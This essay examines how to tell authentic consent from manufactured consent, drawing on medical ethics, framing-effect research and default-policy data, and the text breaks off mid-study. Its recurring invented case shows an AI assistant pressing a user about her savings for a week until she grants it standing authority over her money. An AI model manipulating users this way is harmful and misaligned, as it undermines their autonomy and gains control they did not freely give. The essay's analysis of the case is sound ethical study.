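# Testing whether consent is authentic or manufactured

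## What is authentic consent, and what must a test of it do?

Consent is a person's agreement to something that another proposes to do to her, or with what belongs to her. It matters morally because it can make permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it, and consent that does this is valid. For example, a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs her gravely, but the same operation is permissible if she has validly consented.

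People sometimes say yes for reasons that have little to do with what they want, such as when they were asked, how the request was worded, or how often it was repeated. Authentic consent expresses the person's own values and judgement. Manufactured consent is also real agreement, but the asker's influence has produced it in a way that stops it from expressing those values and that judgement. A signature looks the same in either case, so philosophers and practitioners have looked for tests to tell the two apart.

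### What makes consent valid

According to *Consent and Normativity*, philosophers and common opinion almost universally accept that consent has this power. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes the kind of consent at issue as releasing people from duties. It releases the other party only from duties owed to the person who consents, so a surgeon with a patient's consent may still be doing wrong if another patient needed the operating theatre more. Some agreements also fail whatever the quality of the consent. Simmons (1998), in an earlier encyclopedia article also titled *Consent*, gives the examples of agreeing to commit a crime or to become a slave, which most legal systems will not enforce.

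Medical ethics has worked out the conditions for valid consent in the most detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the person must be competent to decide, have the relevant information, and decide voluntarily. Competence is the capacity to make the kind of decision in question. Three rival legal standards govern what doctors must tell patients: what doctors customarily tell them, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, or what this particular patient would find pertinent given her own, perhaps unreasonable, idea of a good life. The last is closest to authenticity because only it refers to the patient's own values. A decision is voluntary if it is free from controlling influence by others, such as threats, pressure or manipulation.

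Writers in other fields use much the same list. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) sets out criteria for software agents that act on people's behalf. The person who consents should be mentally fit, hold true and complete beliefs, act without coercion, and be neither dominated nor misled by the other party. Singh wrote that AI researchers were then applying consent without any way to represent it or reason about it.

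All these conditions come in degrees, but someone still has to decide whether a surgeon may operate. The legal scholars Levinson and Pozen (2026) point out in *Disconsents* that the law mostly treats consent as either present or absent, while its moral quality varies by degree, since a person can be slightly or badly deceived or intimidated. They reserve the word "assent" for bare acquiescence, which may or may not amount to valid consent. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* includes the suggestion that the necessary degree of voluntariness may vary with the intervention, so a risky operation would require more than a blood test.

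Consent can be valid without being authentic, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a clear explanation, and the patient, who could have followed it, does not bother to listen and signs. Some philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey hold that his consent is valid because he had a fair opportunity to decide well, but it hardly expresses his judgement about the operation. Nobody manufactured his consent either, since the failure to listen was his own. Conversely, a seventeen-year-old may have thought hard about an agreement that the law will not recognise until she is eighteen. So it is a separate question whether manufactured consent is always invalid, and the answer depends partly on what one thinks the validity conditions are for.

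### Coercion, deception and a case that is neither

Most philosophers define coercing someone into consenting as threatening that she will be much worse off if she refuses, compared with how she is now or how she ought to be. The standard example is the mugger's "your money or your life." Medical practice is stricter, since a threat of even slight pain would invalidate a patient's agreement. Many think the agreement would also be invalid if the patient feared that his care would suffer if he refused to join his own doctor's study, even if the doctor had threatened nothing.

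Having no decent alternative is different from being coerced, although people often call both coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant trial with a rich woman whose only life-saving drug has unpleasant side effects. If the lack of good options made his consent involuntary, hers would seem to be involuntary too, and then nobody could permissibly treat her. One proposed solution is that an offer undermines voluntariness only when it unfairly removes options itself, as the mugger's does. Critics reply that "no choice" situations still reduce voluntariness somewhat.

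Deception affects consent by changing what a person believes. A lie about the risks of an operation defeats consent because it violates the information condition. An accurate prognosis in Latin defeats consent for the same reason if the patient cannot understand it.

The following invented case involves neither. Maria keeps her savings in an ordinary bank account and uses an AI assistant for everyday questions. Over a week, the assistant brings up her savings most evenings. It describes leaving the money where it is as losing a little every day, returns to the subject when she mentions her worries about retirement, and praises her for taking charge. What it tells her about fees, risks and likely returns is true and complete, and she can explain it all correctly to a friend. It never threatens her. On the seventh evening, she authorizes the assistant to move her savings between accounts and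 investments without asking her each time. She can withdraw this authority whenever she likes.

Maria is competent and informed, and nobody has forced her. Many people will still suspect that her yes came more from the week of conversations than from her. The suspicion is more serious because that single yes covers every later transfer. Bioethicists usually disapprove of this kind of general consent, in which a patient authorises whatever the doctor thinks best, though they find it easier to accept when the patient can take back control at any time, as Maria can.

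The case is invented but no longer far-fetched. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems shifted people's attitudes more than expert human persuaders did, including world-champion debaters.

### Why the idea of manipulation does not settle the case

The assistant may have manipulated Maria. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places manipulation alongside rational persuasion, deception and coercion. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent. If they are right, and the assistant did manipulate Maria, her consent fails the voluntariness condition after all.

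It is hard to establish that it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the existing accounts into three rough groups, and each fits part of Maria's week. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason, for instance by being hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as influence of which the target is not aware and could not easily become aware. Maria may well not have noticed that talk of losses followed her worries about retirement. But people also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and their targets can see them plainly. The second view treats manipulation as trickery that leaves the target with a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion, or too much attention to something of little relevance. Maria believes nothing false, though the assistant may have fixed her attention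 on one consideration out of proportion to its weight. This view also has difficulty explaining nagging, which need not mislead anyone. The third view explains nagging more easily, because it treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Several philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but this leaves unexplained what the two have in common.

It is also unclear whether the assistant could manipulate anyone if manipulation requires an intention to lead the target astray. Its designers may only have rewarded whatever phrasing got more users to agree. Michael Klenk's account would cover that case, because he thinks it is enough that the influencer disregards whether the method reveals reasons to the target. The definition of manufactured consent used here requires an influence with a certain effect, but no intention.

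Sarah Buss has raised a deeper doubt. She argues that manipulation does not undermine autonomy, because a manipulator typically relies on the target to make her own choice rather than taking it away. Buss is surely right that Maria chose. Her opponents can answer that a person who chooses under pressure, or with a distorted picture of her situation, is less able to pursue the goals she has set herself, and so loses autonomy of some kind. In any case, authenticity is a stricter standard, because Maria could have made the choice herself without it expressing what she values.

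Views differ on what would show that consent is authentic. For the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, an autonomous person acts freely on a plan she has chosen for herself. A different view, drawn from Harry Frankfurt's work, is that autonomy is having the will one wants to have. If Maria has been saving for years to buy a flat in two years' time, and a cautious account was part of that plan, the first view counts against the authenticity of her yes. On the second view, it matters whether she is content to be moved by the wish she now has, and she might be even if that wish doesn't fit her plan.

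### Three families of test

Because there is no accepted list of illegitimate methods, much of the work on this problem starts with the agreement itself and how well it holds up.

One family of tests checks whether a person would still consent if the choice were worded differently. A frame is one of several ways to present the same information about the same options, and changing the frame can be enough to change what people choose. In Maria's case, the test is whether she would have given the authority if the assistant had presented the same figures as gains from moving the money instead of losses from leaving it.

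Another family concerns whether Maria would still give the authority after thinking it over, informed and calm, or after hearing a rival adviser attack the plan. A rival adviser is a second person or AI system that argues against the asker or warns about the asker's methods.

The remaining family is based on later endorsement, which means that the person afterwards approves of what was done or of having agreed to it. In Maria's case, the question is whether she is glad a year later that she said yes.

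Tests based on other wordings or on reflection are counterfactual because they depend on what the person would have said under other conditions. She actually gives or withholds later endorsement, but it comes too late to guide the original decision unless somebody can predict it.

### Defining authenticity, or giving evidence of it

Any of these tests can be offered as a definition of authenticity or only as evidence of it. A philosopher might define authentic consent as consent that holds up under other wordings, so that Maria's consent is authentic if and only if she would have given it under every fair description of the plan. A weaker claim is that consent that holds up under other wordings is more likely to be authentic, just as a high temperature is evidence of infection but not the infection itself.

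One clear case where a test gives the wrong answer refutes it as a definition of authentic consent, but a test offered only as evidence can survive many such cases if it is right often enough to be useful. Objections to an evidential test therefore concern how often it errs and in which direction.

A test of consent can err by approving manufactured consent (a false pass) or by rejecting authentic consent (a false fail). Suppose the assistant manufactured Maria's yes, and the markets then do well. She is delighted, and a later-endorsement test that counted her delight as endorsement would give a false pass. If instead the yes was her own and the markets crash, her regret could produce a false fail.

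Both errors cause harm. After a false pass, the assistant keeps moving Maria's money under an agreement that was never really hers. After a false fail, someone tells a competent adult that her own decision doesn't count. People with unusual values are most at risk of a false fail. Few people would risk their lives by refusing a blood transfusion, but medical ethics protects a Jehovah's Witness's right to do so. A test that treated unusual choices as a sign of manufactured consent would wrong people like her, whether they were refusing or agreeing.

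In a hypothetical set of 1,000 agreements, 100 are manufactured. A test catches 80 per cent of the manufactured agreements but wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the authentic ones. It therefore rejects 80 manufactured agreements and 90 authentic ones, so more than half of its rejections are mistakes. Of the 830 agreements it passes, only 20 are manufactured. Failing such a test might be a reasonable ground for asking Maria to think again, but a poor one for cancelling her decision. A stricter test would pass fewer manufactured agreements but would generally reject more authentic ones.

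Real error rates are much harder to get, because counting errors requires knowing independently which agreements were manufactured. A definition avoids this problem only because it already assumes which ones were.

### Actual and hypothetical consent

Counterfactual tests can lead people to confuse actual consent with hypothetical consent. Actual consent is given in words or by some conventional sign, such as holding out an arm for a needle. Hypothetical consent is what a person would have given if conditions had been different. Doctors rely on something like it in emergencies. When a patient arrives unconscious and nobody can find out her wishes in time, they treat her on the presumption that she would agree if she were able to decide. Critics call such "presumed consent" a fiction, and they have a point if it means that the patient has agreed, but the claim that she would agree may well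 be true.

A claim that someone would consent, even if true, does not normally substitute for actual consent. If Maria takes her neighbour's car without asking, she takes it without his permission, even if he would gladly have lent it to her. The decision was his to make, and her guessing it correctly does not mean he made it. The same principle applies in medical ethics, where much more is at stake. A competent patient's refusal of a substantial intervention stands even if her doctors recommend it and she agreed to it several times before changing her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that patients will refuse treatments that highly reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had. On the usual view, the prediction might be a good reason to talk to the patient again, but it would not permit anyone to treat her against her will.

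A philosophical tradition on the other side uses a hypothetical standard. Kant, for example, tied respect for persons to treating them only in ways to which they could possibly or rationally consent. This standard has some appeal as a limit on what one may do to people. But if it replaced asking them, an adviser who was confident enough that they would consent would never have to ask.

Counterfactual tests avoid the difficulty as long as they are used to examine consent that someone actually gave, not to replace consent that is missing. If Maria had turned the assistant down, proof that she would have agreed after a month of calm reflection would not give it authority over her savings. But she did agree, so proof that she would have refused after such reflection is a reason to doubt the consent she gave.

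## Does consent count if different wording would have changed the answer?

A surgeon tells a patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation, and she agrees to have it. If he had told her that 10 per cent die, she would have refused. She is competent, nobody has threatened her, and both statements are true. Her answers differ because of a framing effect, in which describing the same facts differently changes what people choose. Psychologists have found such effects dozens of times since Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea.

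Philosophers have mostly debated whether her consent is valid. Their answers also bear on whether it is authentic, because a yes that depends on one word seems a poor expression of what she wants.

### A waived right that is also retained

Hanna (2011), in *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects*, argued that the patient's consent is "simply irrelevant" to whether the surgeon may proceed. In his view, consent waives a right. To waive it, the patient has to agree to the operation under a description that covers what matters morally about it, and the survival figure and the mortality figure both do that. She agrees under one and is disposed to refuse under the other, so there are strong grounds for saying both that she has waived her right and that she still has it.

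Hanna does not accept that the patient's yes settles the matter, because he finds it hard to believe that the permissibility of an operation could depend on how somebody phrased a question. He also rejects the reply that her consent is valid as long as she is sufficiently informed, because the amount of information she has is not the only thing that affects her choice. He doesn't think it helps to appeal to what she would have agreed to under better conditions. He concludes that if susceptibility to framing undermines consent, we may have to reconsider whether consent waives rights at all.

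That is a serious drawback, and the argument seems to apply to refusals as well. By that argument, a patient who refuses after hearing the mortality figure, but would have agreed after hearing the survival figure, has given an equally irrelevant answer. Yet few people would let a surgeon operate on her for that reason.

Shlomo Cohen's *Nudging and Informed Consent* (2013) takes a much more relaxed view. A nudge is an influence that predictably changes what people choose while leaving their options open. Cohen concedes that nudging can improperly exploit cognitive weaknesses, but he defends it in a wide range of other conditions and thinks it could let doctors act for a patient's benefit without overriding her choice. One of his arguments relies on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's idea that informed consent exists to prevent coercion and deception. A doctor who quotes an accurate survival figure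 neither coerces nor deceives the patient. Cohen also argues that the preference the patient has after hearing the figure is her actual preference, while the one she would have had with different wording is merely hypothetical.

Blumenthal-Barby (2013), in *On Nudging and Informed Consent*, attacked both arguments. A doctor who yells at a patient until she picks a treatment deceives nobody, but still wrongs her. And if someone else has induced a preference in the patient, in a real sense it isn't hers. Blumenthal-Barby compares the nudger to a meddling neurosurgeon who implants preferences. Even philosophers who allow that a person could act autonomously on an implanted preference would want to know whether she identifies with it. The comparison is strained for a single word choice, since a patient who hears that 90 per cent survive can still think about the other 10. It fits more sustained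 influence better.

### Is the reversal itself the defect?

Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, accepted that consent waives rights but denied that a tendency to switch answers between equivalent frames is enough to invalidate it. He distinguished between patients who are insufficiently informed because the doctor described the operation inadequately and those who failed to understand an adequate description. Two frames could contain the same information but differ in how well patients understand it. If talk of death regularly confuses patients, even subtly, describing the operation in terms of mortality may not be adequate on its own, and a disposition to refuse under that description would be weak evidence against a yes given under a clearer one. This suggests that a reversal may or may not indicate a problem with the consent.

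In *Consent's Been Framed*, Chwang (2016) argues that framing effects invalidate consent wherever ignorance would. Someone who buys a bicycle without knowing how often cyclists are badly hurt has still validly bought it, even if the figures would have put him off. But a patient who agrees to surgery in similar ignorance may not have given valid consent. Chwang tentatively offers two reasons for the difference. Medical decisions usually have higher stakes, so it matters more that they are autonomous, and doctors know far more about medicine than patients can reasonably find out. He thinks both reasons also apply to framing. A patient who cannot reason consistently is less likely to choose autonomously, just as an ignorant one is, and someone on the medical team ought to know about framing.

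One might object that frames change what people value, so the patient is not being inconsistent. Chwang replies that it is irrational to change one's values merely because of the wording. He confines his argument to medicine, but his reasons seem to apply to Maria too, because her savings matter a great deal to her and her assistant knows much more about investments than she does.

Director (2024) argues in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* that framing no more undermines consent in medicine than in ordinary sales. A furniture salesman who says that 90 per cent of his couches last over five years, knowing that this sells more couches than saying that 10 per cent do not, still makes a consensual sale. High stakes and unequal knowledge do not set medicine apart, because house purchases also have high stakes and mechanics also know more than their customers. Doctors do have a duty to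 benefit their patients, so a doctor who uses framing to get a patient to agree to a needless procedure violates his duty of care, but Director holds that her consent is still valid.

According to Director, Hanna relies on the principle that consent is invalid if it depends on an arbitrary influence, and everyday life is full of counterexamples. People agree to sex partly because of how someone smells, and to plans with friends because they happen to be in a good mood. A waiter would not refuse to bring a customer's salad just because she would have ordered the steak if he had mentioned that instead. The waiter example is a poor parallel, because mentioning the steak tells the customer about a different dish, whereas rewording a choice is supposed to add no information.

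Director admits that a narrower principle is more plausible, namely that consent is invalid if it depends on something that should be irrelevant to the decision. He still rejects it because he thinks it would let others interfere with competent adults merely for being irrational. That is a serious objection to Hanna, because on Hanna's view the patient's answer stops mattering. It has less force against Chwang. If the patient's consent is invalid on Chwang's view, the surgeon lacks permission and has to talk to her again, but nobody gains a right to treat her against her will.

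### Two ways to say that she would have agreed anyway

Even if framing sometimes invalidates consent, a patient who would have said yes anyway seems to have little to complain about. Chwang distinguishes two versions of this idea and accepts only one.

Chwang rejects the claim that consent is valid if the patient would consent if she were immune to framing effects. His practical objection is that doctors cannot apply this condition, because they cannot observe what a patient would say if her mind worked differently, though a simulation of her might offer an estimate. His more fundamental objection is that here too, hypothetical consent cannot replace actual consent. A surgeon who kept quiet about the risks cannot excuse himself by pointing out that the patient would have agreed if she had known them.

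He accepts the condition that the patient *would still consent if any alternate frame were used*. Suppose Anna says yes to the survival figure and would say no to the mortality figure, but would settle on yes if she were cured of her susceptibility to framing. Beth says yes to the survival figure and would also say yes to the mortality figure or a pie chart. Anna would consent if she were immune, but her actual yes still depends on the surgeon's choice of words, while Beth's does not. Because Beth would agree under any alternate frame, she is by definition not subject to the framing effect, and this is a fact about the consent she actually gave.

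That fact is still awkward to check, because if the surgeon gives Beth the mortality figure after the survival figure, she has heard both and may want to appear consistent. Chwang focuses more on making the condition true than on checking it, and his method is debiasing, which means removing the framing effect. The doctor might explain that 90 per cent survival and 10 per cent mortality are the same fact, and that people tend to react differently to the two. Or he might have the patient write down the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment, which eliminated the effect in one study Chwang cites.

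Chwang thinks that if a patient remains susceptible after an honest attempt at debiasing, the validity of her consent depends on what consent is for. Someone who thinks consent should secure fully rational, autonomous decisions will say hers is worthless, but someone who thinks it should give patients a reasonable chance to opt out may accept the doctor's good-faith effort as enough.

### The search for a neutral frame

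To avoid distorting patients' answers, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp proposed that doctors disclose all the relevant frames, including both the survival and mortality figures. But the doctor has to mention one figure first, and a patient might accept "90% survival, 10% mortality" yet refuse "10% mortality, 90% survival" because she focuses on whichever she hears first. Chwang adds that just hearing the word "survival" may make some patients too optimistic by their own standards. How often these effects occur is an empirical question. Yeo (2024), in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, cites evidence against similar order effects and recommends presuming that a frame doesn't mislead until someone shows that it does.

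Chwang notes some evidence that pie charts, which use no words, can eliminate framing effects, but he still regards a chart as a third frame. A patient who pays more attention to red than to blue might accept the operation when survival is shown in red and refuse it when death is, and neither colour scheme is more neutral than the other. Even a chart that favoured neither gains nor losses might not show what a particular patient wants. Chwang imagines two patients who would both refuse the operation when given the mortality figure and accept it when shown the chart. Possibly only one of them authentically wants it. Some people identify with their aversion to losses, and for them a frame that reduces that aversion may be the one that distorts their choice.

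Chwang's any-frame condition requires a person to give the same answer under every wording, so nobody has to decide which wording is the right one. But every statement has infinitely many equivalents, so nobody can try them all, and someone has to choose which to test. Chwang would ask doctors to deal only with the most important framing effects. Whoever chooses the wordings then has some control over whose consent passes.

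### If framing is unavoidable, is it harmless?

Brooks (2013), in *Should we nudge informed consent?*, called nudges inescapable and thought Cohen's defence of them should therefore be more robust. Director gives the argument in more detail. Even if framing is manipulative and manipulation always counts to some extent against an action, it counts equally against both frames when the surgeon must use one or the other. The manipulation gives him no reason to prefer either, so he should pick the frame that is better for the patient, given what she wants.

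This argument works for choosing between two equally manipulative frames, but it fails if the surgeon could do something less manipulative than either, such as debiasing. Director is "extremely doubtful" that debiasing works, and quotes Blumenthal-Barby's later judgement that there is little evidence that educating people about biases rids them of those biases. But Chwang cites studies in which simple exercises reduced framing effects, and even partly successful debiasing would give the surgeon a less manipulative option. Director adds that respect for consent would not require debiasing even if it worked, but he needs his other arguments to support that claim, because the unavoidability of framing cannot.

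The surgeon has to use some wording, but he does not have to choose it for its effect on her answer. The philosopher Robert Noggle imagines a man in a crowded subway car who cannot help bumping into people, and who deliberately bumps a rival job candidate out of the door. Director replies that the example shows only that people should not bump others harmfully. Yet the man's purpose seems to be part of what makes his act wrong. A surgeon who always gives both figures, in an order fixed beforehand, still influences his patients, but he does not choose the words most likely to get a yes.

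Finally, the fact that framing is unavoidable may excuse the surgeon without making the patient's consent valid. If no interpreter is available, he may be blameless for failing to explain the operation, but she remains uninformed. Director anticipates this problem and argues separately that framing does not undermine autonomy. On one view, a choice is autonomous if it fits the person's desires, however she came to make it, so framing that steers her towards what she wants does no harm. This view is less helpful when she has given contrary answers and no one is sure what she wants, which is when a test would be most useful.

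On a rival view of autonomy, it matters how a person came to have a desire. Director thinks local influence in a conversation is too weak to undermine autonomy on this view, unlike control over a person's whole environment. Maria's week with the assistant falls somewhere between the two.

### Do equivalent frames give the same information?

The debate so far has mostly assumed that the two figures tell the patient the same thing. The psychologists Sher and McKenzie question this in *Framing Effects and Rationality* (2008). Two statements are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if the speaker's choice between them tells the listener nothing relevant to her decision.

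In one of their experiments, participants rolled a die six times and described the result. For some, one side was black and five were white, and for others it was the reverse. When black came up exactly three times, 83 per cent of those with mostly white dice reported the number of blacks, compared with 36 per cent of those with mostly black dice. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected. In a related experiment, participants poured water from a full glass into an empty one and were then asked for either a "half-full" or a "half-empty" glass. They were more likely to supply the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty one, so listeners seem to pick up on the pattern too. The size of the effect varies with the task. In *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?* (2018), 40 per cent of participants chose "half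 full" over "half empty" when the reference point was low, and 21 per cent when it was high.

Sher and McKenzie use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to show why a rational listener should care about a speaker's choice of wording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surgeons quote the survival figure for 80 per cent of operations that are safer than usual and 40 per cent of those that are riskier, and the mortality figure for the rest. A patient initially thinks her operation is equally likely to be either type. Hearing the survival figure should raise her probability that it is safer than usual to two-thirds (0.4 ÷ 0.6), while hearing the mortality figure should lower it to a quarter (0.1 ÷ 0.4). She would be foolish to ignore which figure the surgeon quoted if she had no better information about how risky such operations normally are.

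A speaker's choice of frame can also work as a recommendation. Sher and McKenzie had people read that a research team was either excellent or dreadful and then describe it. The team's success rate was the same in both cases, but people who had read that it was excellent were much more likely to give that rate rather than the failure rate. A patient who trusts her surgeon may therefore be right to take the survival figure as encouragement. Sher and McKenzie leave open how much the information conveyed by a frame explains framing effects in choices between a certain outcome and a gamble.

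Two descriptions meant to be equivalent may convey different numbers. Yeo draws on experiments by the psychologist Mandel, who used a problem about a disease that experts expect to kill 600 people. Participants choose between saving 200 people for certain and taking a one-third chance of saving everyone, or between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. In one experiment, 64 per cent said they had read figures like "400 die" as meaning "at least" that number, and 30 per cent had read them as exact. In another, 67.7 per cent made the inconsistent choices typical of a framing effect when the wording included "at least", while 73.3 per cent chose consistently when it included "exactly".

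Yeo concludes that a doctor who quotes only one figure may be misleading the patient. This also answers Director's claim that frames cannot deceive because they are equivalent by definition, because defining frames as equivalent does not determine how patients understand them. However, other researchers have failed to replicate Mandel's finding that the framing effect depends on the "at least" reading, and Al (2024), in *Is framing of treatment options misleading?*, doubts that the research applies to treatment decisions. Even so, Yeo's remedy takes almost no effort, since the doctor need only add "exactly" or give both figures.

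The test can therefore wrongly reject authentic consent. If a patient would refuse after hearing the mortality figure because she infers that the operation is unusually dangerous, her refusal is a sensible response to apparent new information. It doesn't show that the wording alone produced her earlier yes. A fairer test would tell her how risky comparable operations are and that the wording was chosen at random, so she would have no reason to infer anything from it.

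Some sensitivity to frames may be rational even then. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), rationality does not generally require people to respond alike to logically equivalent descriptions. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Rational framing effects* (2022) that different frames can draw attention to different reasons. Macbeth can be drawn to bravely taking the throne and repelled by murdering the king, while knowing that they are the same act. Bermúdez has complicated cases like this in mind, but *Even simple framing effects are rational* (Flusberg, Thibodeau and Holmes, 2022) extends the claim to simple ones. If that is right, Chwang is too quick to call such reversals irrational. A patient who reverses her answer may have good reasons for both answers that she has not yet weighed against each other.

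### What an unchanged answer is evidence of

If a patient says yes under every wording on a fair list, then the asker's choice among those wordings did not produce her yes. This claim needs no neutral wording, because it only compares the wordings with each other. But it does not show that her consent is authentic. Chwang considers the objection that a patient might consent under every wording if told to think like a scientist, and refuse under every wording if told to think like an insurance agent. He replies that there is no evidence that this happens, and that further debiasing could deal with it if it did. Still, if it did happen, both answers would be stable across wordings, so stability could not show which one was her own.

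A changed answer is harder to interpret. The patient may have misunderstood one of the figures, inferred something from it, or been undecided all along. A surgeon who learns that the patient's answer would change has good reason to go through the figures with her and ask again, but the change alone does not show that anyone manufactured her consent.

In Maria's case, someone could reword the assistant's final request to describe the gains from moving the money, or present it as a table of exact figures with the returns on comparable investments. If she says yes every time, the talk of losing a little every day did not decide her answer on the seventh evening. But suppose she began the week saving for her flat and ended it wanting above all to build up a large sum for retirement and to feel that she had taken charge. She hears every wording after her aims have changed, so her answer would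 likely stay the same. Blumenthal-Barby's neurosurgeon would get the same result, since a patient with an implanted desire for surgery will probably want it however the surgeon describes it. People often change their aims in conversation, sometimes for good reasons, so the change does not prove that the assistant manufactured Maria's consent. Rewording the last question cannot show whether it did, because that requires knowing what she would have wanted without that week of conversations.

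## How can stability across wordings be measured?

A doctor can record what a patient says after hearing the survival figure, but usually can't know what the patient would have said after hearing the mortality figure instead. Asking the patient again may not reveal it, so researchers mostly give different wordings to different people and compare the groups. The comparison can help show how common sensitivity to wording is, but it can't settle whether that sensitivity invalidates consent.

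### Estimating how many people would not switch

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, worked out what such a comparison shows about people who would choose the same option either way. Their example is an internet company that wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. An opt-in policy requires a customer's permission, while an opt-out policy lets the company use her data unless she objects. Suppose 40 per cent of customers allow it under opt-in and 65 per cent under opt-out. A customer who merely fails to object may not have consented at all, but the arithmetic is the same for any two frames.

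The opt-out policy pushes customers towards agreeing. If nobody reacts against that push, the 40 per cent who agree under opt-in would also agree under opt-out, and the 35 per cent who object under opt-out would also withhold permission under opt-in. Goldin and Reck call this combined 75 per cent of customers consistent. The other 25 per cent accept the default under either policy.

| | Would refuse under opt-in | Would agree under opt-in |
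|---|---|---|
| **Would refuse under opt-out** | 35% | 0% |
| **Would agree under opt-out** | 25% | 40% |

Of the consistent customers, 0.40 ÷ 0.75, or about 53 per cent, prefer to agree. In general, let Y(0) be the share of people who agree when the frame pushes against agreement, and Y(1) the share who agree when it pushes towards agreement. The consistent share is Y(0) + 1 − Y(1), and the proportion of consistent people who prefer to agree is

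Y(0) ÷ (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)).

The formula needs only one answer from each person, but it relies on four assumptions. First, the frame must not change which option people actually prefer, as it might if they took it as advice. Second, the frame a person sees must be unrelated to how she would choose, which the company can ensure by assigning policies at random. Third, anyone who would choose the same option under both frames must really prefer it. Finally, the frame must push everyone it affects in the same direction.

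The final assumption is easy to doubt, because some customers may resent a company that presumes their agreement and refuse under opt-out, although they would have agreed if asked. Suppose 10 per cent of customers are like this. They belong both to the 40 per cent who agree under opt-in and to the 35 per cent who object under opt-out, so the calculation wrongly includes them twice in the consistent share. The true share would be 55 per cent instead of 75. At the extreme, 35 per cent of customers could be like this, which would leave only 5 per cent consistent, all of whom would agree under both opt-in and opt-out.

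Without this assumption, Goldin and Reck can still conclude that at least 53 per cent of consistent customers prefer to agree. The share of people who are consistent matters more for a test of consent, but the estimate of it becomes much less precise, since anything from 5 to 75 per cent would fit the same data.

### What the figures reveal about one person

A company that knows 75 per cent of its customers are consistent still does not know which ones. A customer's own answer helps a little. If no customer would choose against the default under both wordings, a customer who agreed under opt-in must be consistent, because she agreed even though the default was refusal. But of every 65 customers who agree under opt-out, 40 would also have agreed under opt-in and 25 would not.

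Suppose the makers of Maria's assistant randomly assigned users to see the final request worded in terms of either losses or gains, and 65 per cent agreed to the loss wording and 40 per cent to the gain wording. Maria agreed to the loss wording. Judging from these percentages alone, there is a 62 per cent chance that she would also have agreed to the gain wording. That is a poor basis for upholding or cancelling her decision, though it might be a good reason to change the wording for everyone.

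### A pension plan that changed its default

Goldin and Reck applied their formula to a large American health care and insurance firm. In April 1998, the firm began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1 per cent under the old opt-in policy and 85.9 per cent under the new one. If the four assumptions hold, 63.2 per cent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 per cent of those preferred to enrol.

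The firm did not assign the policies at random, but the employees it hired before and after the change had similar recorded characteristics. There is also some evidence that employees did not take the default as advice, since those the firm had not enrolled automatically did not move their contributions to the new default rate.

The preferences of the other 36.8 per cent are much harder to determine. If they had the same preferences as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay, about 71 per cent of them preferred to enrol. Goldin and Reck also tried a model in which people stay with the default when little is at stake for them, which lowered the estimate to 56 per cent. Both estimates assume that people who follow the default have a preference to discover. Goldin and Reck leave open the view that these people have no preference that matters, in which case the analysis should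 cover only the consistent group.

Employees earning over $50,000 were also about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, after adjusting for age, sex and race. A test that rejected every answer likely to change with the frame would therefore have rejected low-paid employees' answers far more often. Some of those rejections would presumably have been mistaken, since a person can follow a default and still get what she wants.

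### Influences that act under every frame

A person can make the same choice when the frame changes and still be making a mistake. Goldin and Reck imagine people choosing between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, with one or the other set as the default. Some people ignore the default but take the smaller sum either way because they are so drawn to immediate money, although the larger sum would serve them better. Because their choices are consistent, the formula treats their impatience as a preference.

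Something similar could have happened at the pension firm. Most of the consistent employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000 appeared to prefer not to enrol. They may have been impatient, or they may have expected to leave before they had worked there for two years, when the firm's contributions would become theirs. Goldin and Reck found that groups whose members tended to leave within two years were also the least inclined to enrol. This makes the second explanation more plausible but does not rule out the first, since impatient people may also change jobs more often.

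Maria's week of conversations may have had an influence of this kind, and detecting it would require varying the conversations as well as the wording. Goldin and Reck suggest a similar approach to impatience, in which choices are observed both when the earlier payment is immediate and when both payments are in the future. The assistant's makers could randomly give some users the week of conversations and others only the final request. They would then learn how often such a week changes people's answers, but not whether it changed Maria's.

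### How large are framing effects?

When two randomly assigned groups see different wordings, the difference in their rates of agreement limits how many people could be consistent, even if some people move in the opposite direction from most. If agreement differs by 17 percentage points, then, leaving sampling error aside, at least 17 per cent of people would change their answer with the wording, so at most 83 per cent are consistent.

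*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil and colleagues, 1982) reports the best-known medical experiment on wording. In it, 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. In the survival frame, participants were told that of 100 patients who had surgery, 90 survived the treatment, 68 were alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 who had radiation, all survived the treatment, but 77 were alive after one year and 22 after five. The mortality frame gave the corresponding numbers of deaths.

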